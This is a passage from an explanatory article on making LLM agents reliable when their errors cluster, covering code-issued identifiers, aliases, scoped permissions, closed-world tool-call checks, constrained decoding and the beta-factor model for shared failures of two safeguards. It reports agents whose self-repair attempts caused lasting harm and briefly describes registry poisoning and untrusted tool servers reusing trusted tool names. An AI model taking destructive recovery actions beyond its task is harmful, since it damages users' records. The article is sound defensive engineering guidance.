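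The valid set can also change while the model stays the same. If the shop grows from 50,000 live orders to 500,000, a random number becomes ten times as likely to match one. If the shop has saved its assistant's wrong numbers, it can check them against the new order list without calling the model again. If the model or the prompt changes, it has to collect new errors.

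## Repairing the argument

If a system's errors are not scattered, the developer can either change the system or correct the calculation. Most changes to the system reduce the number of errors or the share that hit something valid. A few popular changes reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect.

### Taking the model out of the step

The most reliable repair is to use ordinary code for the step. A proper random number generator doesn't favor familiar values, so code should create passwords, order numbers and anything else that has to be unpredictable or unique. Suppose the shop replaced its eight-digit numbers with random ten-character codes made of letters and digits. There would be about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible codes, and a code the model made up would match one of the 50,000 live orders about once in 73 billion tries. As with random UUIDs, this holds even if the model keeps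 making up the same few codes.

Code should also create the labels that prevent repeated actions. When an agent retries a payment, the payment service can recognize the repeat from an idempotency key, a label that stays the same for every attempt at one operation. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) let a model supply these keys in a pilot with 17 episodes. This did not detectably reduce harm, because the model wrote a new key for the same operation. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) put the keys in the code around the tool. That code also checked whether the first attempt had worked before trying again, and the combination significantly reduced duplicate actions.

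Code can also carry exact values from one tool to the next. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), most agent frameworks pass values between components as text, so the model often has to copy them. If it copies each value correctly 99.9% of the time, it will copy 1,000 values without a mistake only 37% of the time. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this compounding to help explain why perfect copies become rare beyond a certain length. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the model instead writes a reference, such as "the identifier of the first event that call 1 returned", in a short notation, and the software fills in the value. This keeps the model from miscopying the identifier, but the model can still refer to the wrong event.

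The software between the model and the tool also has to deliver the call unchanged. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell commands from real use of the coding agent Claude Code. Its command tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without an error message 80.7% of the time. A method that judged failures from the agents' records attributed 95.1% of them to the model, although the software had caused more than half.

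Sometimes the model has to write identifiers itself, for example when it sorts customers' messages by topic. Code can replace each long identifier with a short alias, such as 17, and translate the aliases back afterwards. Hale's *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad* describes a test in which Boundary, a company that makes a language for writing prompts, had Claude Haiku group 200 items under 100 identifiers.

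| Identifiers in the prompt | Errors, run 1 | Errors, run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUIDs | 29 | 68 | 48.5 |
| Whole numbers from the start | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| UUIDs replaced by whole-number aliases | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The errors include misspelled identifiers, missing identifiers and wrong counts. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the two UUID runs differ so much, and it also depends on the task. With 100 items and 50 identifiers, each approach produced only 2 to 4 errors.

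The model makes fewer mistakes with short aliases, but code may no longer be able to detect the ones it makes, a drawback these totals don't show. A misspelled UUID matches nothing, so code can detect it. In Hale's code, the 100 aliases run from 0 to 99, so any wrong number in that range belongs to another group. Developers can reduce this problem by drawing the aliases at random from a larger range. With 100 aliases among 10,000 four-digit codes, a randomly mistyped code would match another alias only about 1% of the time. Adding the record type to each alias, as in "order-4831" and "customer-7706", also lets code detect a value in the wrong field. Neither change helps if the model copies another order's alias from the prompt.

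### Limiting what a wrong value can do

Code translates only the aliases it has issued, so the model can't reach any record outside the prompt. Permissions can also restrict the model. The shop could let its assistant change only the orders of the customer who is logged in, and take the customer's identity from the login, not from the model. This rule would block all of the assistant's actions on other customers' orders, of which there were at least 3,000 a year in the original example, without making the model more accurate. If a customer had two orders, the assistant could still cancel the wrong one.

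Someone has to decide which of a tool's arguments need a strict check. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) calls an argument authority-bearing if changing it can change who acts, who receives something, which resource the call affects, or what the call has the authority to run. For an email, the recipient and the attachment are authority-bearing, while the subject and body are only content. In the paper's experiments, a table supplied with the tools listed each argument's role. When software had to infer the roles of 150 arguments from third-party tools, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. A missed argument skips the strict check, so developers should declare the roles themselves.

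A check can also compare an action's arguments with the values the task requires. In one trial in *From Evidence to Action*, an agent had to submit a bibliography called "cites_filtered_v3" for a review called "rev_cutoff_61". It had read both identifiers but submitted "cset_filtered_61", which seems to mix the two. The test software caught the mismatch and blocked the action. Outside a test, software that already has the right value can usually fill it in without the model.

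If the software has no correct value to check against, it can require a second field, such as the customer's postcode, and act only if both fields match the same record. This catches most mistyped order numbers. It doesn't catch the error when a model copies both fields from the wrong record, so the second field should come from a separate source, such as a form the customer filled in.

The shop can also reduce the harm from mistakes by making actions reversible, for instance by holding each cancellation for an hour. *Small agents should know what their tools do* allows a destructive call only after the user confirms it. The confirmation message should show details that code has looked up, such as the item and the delivery address. If it shows only an order number, the customer may not notice that the number belongs to a different order.

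An agent that tries to repair its own mistakes can cause more of them. Trofimov and Novikov examined 143 cases in which an agent's code had failed after some of its changes had already taken effect. In 30 of them, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting the sample, they estimated the rate at 24.6%. A rule that searched for repeated calls found only 41% of the harm. So a shop that wants reversible cancellations should write and test the undo step in advance.

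### Checking against a trusted list

Closed-world resolution treats a list as complete and rejects anything that isn't on it. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) applies this to tool calls. Before a call runs, a program checks that the tool is on the list and accepts every argument in the call, that no required argument is missing, and that each value has the right type.

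Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke mistakes and recorded 322 hallucinated calls. Models named a nonexistent tool 34 times when they wrote calls as free text and 3 times when they used an interface that enforced the list of available tools. The full system stops all 322 calls, but this result follows from the definitions, so it isn't an independent test.

The check can't detect a call to the wrong tool if the arguments fit that tool's fields. Iyer scripted 400 calls that combined one tool's name with another tool's arguments, and 61 of them (15%) passed because similar tools used the same fields. On another list of tools, whose fields overlapped less, 1.5% passed.

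The program should reject near misses instead of correcting them. Iyer also tested a lenient version that accepted any name within one character of a real tool's name. It let through 33% of the calls to invented tools, and could turn a near miss into a call to a real tool. Tarkhanov (2025) explains how the web framework Rails can do something similar by accident. If a model makes up an invoice UUID that begins with "22ecb3fd", a lookup that searches the text for digits will find 22 and open invoice 22. The UUID's 122 random bits offer no protection because the lookup uses only the first two characters.

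A list can also contain the same name twice. Some agents use tools from several servers, and an untrusted server may offer a "delete_file" tool with the same name as the trusted one. In a test with several servers, Iyer recorded 154 hallucinated calls, 114 of which used a name that more than one server offered. The program rejects calls that use only a shared name, including legitimate ones, until the model specifies the server. Iyer avoids blocking most of the legitimate calls by letting the software choose when the servers are equally trusted.

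A rejection can help the agent correct itself. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, the software rejects the made-up station code BOND-1 and returns the six valid codes, so the agent can try again with S4. The agent also needs to know what the codes mean. If it had only the codes S1 to S6, it would have to guess, and the software would accept any of the six, even if it was the wrong station.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that restricts package names to a list while the model is still writing. The program detects commands to install Python packages. As the model writes a package name, the program blocks every token that can't lead to one of the 706,618 names on its copy of the PyPI list, and it lets the name end only when it is a complete entry. In the main test, between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages that five older models recommended without PackMonitor didn't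 exist. With PackMonitor, every package they recommended existed, as the method guarantees.

The guarantee covers only whether the package exists. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests "google-protobuf" for a library whose PyPI name is "protobuf". Once the model has written "google-", PackMonitor can't delete it, so the model has to complete a listed name that starts with "google-". Without PackMonitor, DeepSeek-Coder invented 155 of the 1,847 package names it gave. With PackMonitor, all 1,648 names it gave were real, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure how many were the packages users needed.

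Attackers can also add names to a public registry. If someone registers malware under an invented name, the next update puts that name on PackMonitor's list. Churilov calls this "oracle poisoning" and finds that the conditions for it occur, but rarely. A company can give PackMonitor its own list of approved packages instead, but then someone has to review each new package.

### When every answer has to be valid

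Forcing every output into the valid set raises the hit rate to 1. Suppose an agent writes a wrong identifier in 1% of its calls, and 1% of those identifiers match a real record. It will act on the wrong record 100 times in a million calls. If a constraint halves the error rate but makes every remaining wrong identifier match a real record, the agent will act on the wrong record 5,000 times. The constraint would have to cut the error rate a hundredfold to keep that number at 100.

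This comparison assumes that the system detects invalid identifiers. In the factory test, it usually didn't, so adding a list of codes reduced detection only slightly. The agent made no errors in the 72 calls with the list, but with so few calls, the true error rate could be as high as about 4%.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured the effect of forcing small models to write JSON. Three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters answered the same questions both with a prompt that asked for JSON and with constrained decoding, in which the software blocks any token that would break the required format.

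| Output | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid format | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer, valid format | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid format | 38.5% | about 0% |

Enforcing the format did not increase the number of usable correct answers. It mostly replaced outputs that a program would have rejected with wrong answers that it would accept.

In another of Ray's tests, a small model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. The format was always valid, but enforcing it cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 had only the meeting length wrong. One listed a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept. Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem freely, then converting its answer to the required format.

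Constrained decoding does less harm to models that already format their calls correctly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that it changed the accuracy of such Llama and Mistral models by 0.0 percentage points, so it didn't improve their calls either. Constrained decoding is still useful when a format error would stop the system. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that it raised the share of valid outputs from five small models from between 78.6% and 92.9% to 100%. The format failures had persisted across temperatures and repeated samples, so asking again would rarely have fixed them.

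Limiting the model to a list can also make it less likely to decline. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) restricted three small Qwen3 models to ten tool names and "None". The models chose the right tool more often when there was one. But when no tool was suitable, their rate of correct refusals fell in four of six tests, by as much as 29.5 percentage points, even though "None" was on the list.

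It is usually safer to let the model write identifiers freely, then to reject the invalid ones and count the rejections. An increase in rejections may be an early warning that the model is also writing more wrong identifiers that happen to be valid.

### Making errors more random

Developers who rely on voting can try to make the errors vary by presenting the problem differently in each call. Suppose the shop's assistant picks the first of two orders whenever it is unsure. Five calls that list the orders in the same sequence will all give the same answer, but if code shuffles the orders before each call, the answers will usually split, and the shop can ask the customer which order they mean. In Ezaki and colleagues' study, agents chose almost independently when each saw a different random identifier. Shuffling doesn't help with errors that come from the content, such as a familiar answer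 that no longer fits.

For a few mathematical problems, randomizing the input gives a guarantee. In 1990, the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to correct a program that is wrong on some inputs by running it on random inputs instead. The problem must be *random self-reducible*, meaning that the answer for any input can be computed from the answers for random inputs.

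Suppose a program should multiply a number x by 17 and give the remainder after division by 101. It is always wrong for 5 of the 101 possible inputs, and one of them is 7. Asking about 7 repeatedly would give a wrong answer every time. Instead, code picks a random number r from 0 to 100 and uses the fact that

17(x + r) − 17r = 17x,

which also holds for remainders. If r is 40, code asks the program about 47 and 40. The correct answers are 92 and 74, and their difference is 18, which is the correct answer for 7.

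Taken separately, 7 + r (reduced to its remainder) and r are each equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs. Each therefore has a 5 in 101 chance of being one of the five that the program gets wrong, whichever those are, so both answers are right at least 90% of the time. If code repeats this with 15 independently chosen values of r, the chance that most of the results are wrong is at most about 3 in 100,000. The program's errors are still concentrated on the same five inputs, but the random choice of r determines whether the calculation uses any of them.

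Few practical tasks allow this. For example, there is no way to add a random number to the question "Which order does this customer mean?" and then subtract it from the answer. The method also requires a low error rate on uniformly random inputs, and a language model may do worse on those than on familiar ones. When a problem has the right structure, as multiplication does, ordinary code can often solve it without a language model.

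### Guarantees for any kind of error

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Code can multiply proposed factors together, or confirm that a sorted list is in order and contains exactly the original items. A wrong answer fails such a check whether it is random, familiar or deliberately misleading.

When an exact check would be too slow, a random one may be enough. Suppose a model claims that the product of two large square grids of numbers, A and B, is C. Multiplying two n × n grids in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check that takes only about n². Code picks a random list r of zeros and ones, and tests whether

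A(Br) = Cr.

If C is wrong, this test detects it at least half the time. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column j. Switching the jth number in r between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so the sides can't be equal both before and after the switch. At least half of the possible lists therefore expose the error. Twenty tests, each with a new random list, miss a wrong C less than once in a million times, provided the model can't predict the lists.

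Interactive proofs apply the same idea to a conversation. A checker with limited computing power asks a more powerful system a series of questions that depend on random choices. If the system's claim is false, the checker will almost certainly catch an inconsistency, whatever strategy the system uses. AI safety via debate draws on this theory, but a human judge replaces the exact check at the end, so debate still needs an assumption about human errors.

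These guarantees apply only to the property that the program checks. Mansoor and colleagues' code checks whether a tool call had its intended effect, so if an agent asks to cancel the wrong order, the code could correctly confirm the cancellation. Ghanem argues that fixed rules and formal proofs restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, but someone still has to decide what the specification should require.

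### Adding a term for shared failures

When no exact check is available, developers can keep two imperfect safeguards and correct the calculation. Suppose each safeguard fails with probability p, and a share c of those failures has a common cause that affects both. Then

probability that both fail = cp + ((1 − c)p)².

If each safeguard misses 1% of bad outputs and 10% of the failures are shared, this gives

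0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011.

Both safeguards therefore miss about 0.11% of bad outputs, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model.

Nearly all of the 0.11% comes from shared failures. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the figure only to about 0.10%. Halving the rate of shared failures would lower it to about 0.06%. Developers therefore gain more from making two safeguards less alike than from adding another similar one.

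To estimate how often both safeguards miss the same bad output, developers can collect bad outputs that the first safeguard missed and count how many the second also misses. If the failures are independent, the second will miss about 1% of them. If 10% of the failures are shared, it will miss about 11%. Collecting 100 misses by the first safeguard takes about 10,000 bad outputs. If the second then misses 11 of the 100, its true miss rate on such outputs could still be anywhere from about 6% to 19%.

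For two language models, 10% is probably too optimistic. It corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.10, while 0.26 was typical of the pairs Gorbett and colleagues tested. Ghanem lists what two systems may share: training data, the underlying model, training methods, tools and prompts, checking methods, and the standard they check against. Choosing a model from another company changes the training methods and perhaps the underlying model, but much of the training data usually overlaps.

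The beta-factor model is crude because it treats each failure as either entirely shared or entirely separate. Ghanem's model, like Eckhardt and Lee's, lets the chance of failure vary across situations, so it also covers safeguards that make up for each other's weaknesses.

### What the repairs cost

| Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Aliases | Code to translate them, but fewer tokens: 24 for a UUID and 1 for a three-digit number, according to Hale |
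| Scoped permissions | Someone has to list the authority-bearing arguments of each tool |
| Trusted list of identifiers | 4 to 8 hours to write one for a new industry, plus 1 to 3 days of research, in *The Semantic Training Gap* |
| Constrained decoding | 1.6% to 3.7% lower speed with one program and 9% to 13% with another on most models, in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* |
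| PackMonitor | 7% to 28% more time per response |
| Randomized presentation | An extra model call for each version of the prompt |
| Second model as a checker | At least one extra call per output, and some good outputs rejected |

Aliases and scoped permissions are good places to start because they take little work and don't require changing the model. Constrained decoding and PackMonitor require control over which tokens the model can produce, and a company using another company's model may not have that control.

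Counting possible identifiers is good enough if valid identifiers are random and very rare among the possible ones, the lookup requires an exact match, and the model has no access to a valid identifier that is wrong for the task. An assistant that handles one order at a time, using the random ten-character codes, could meet all three conditions. If the shop later gave it whole email threads to read, the third condition could fail, and the shop would need scoped permissions or another check.
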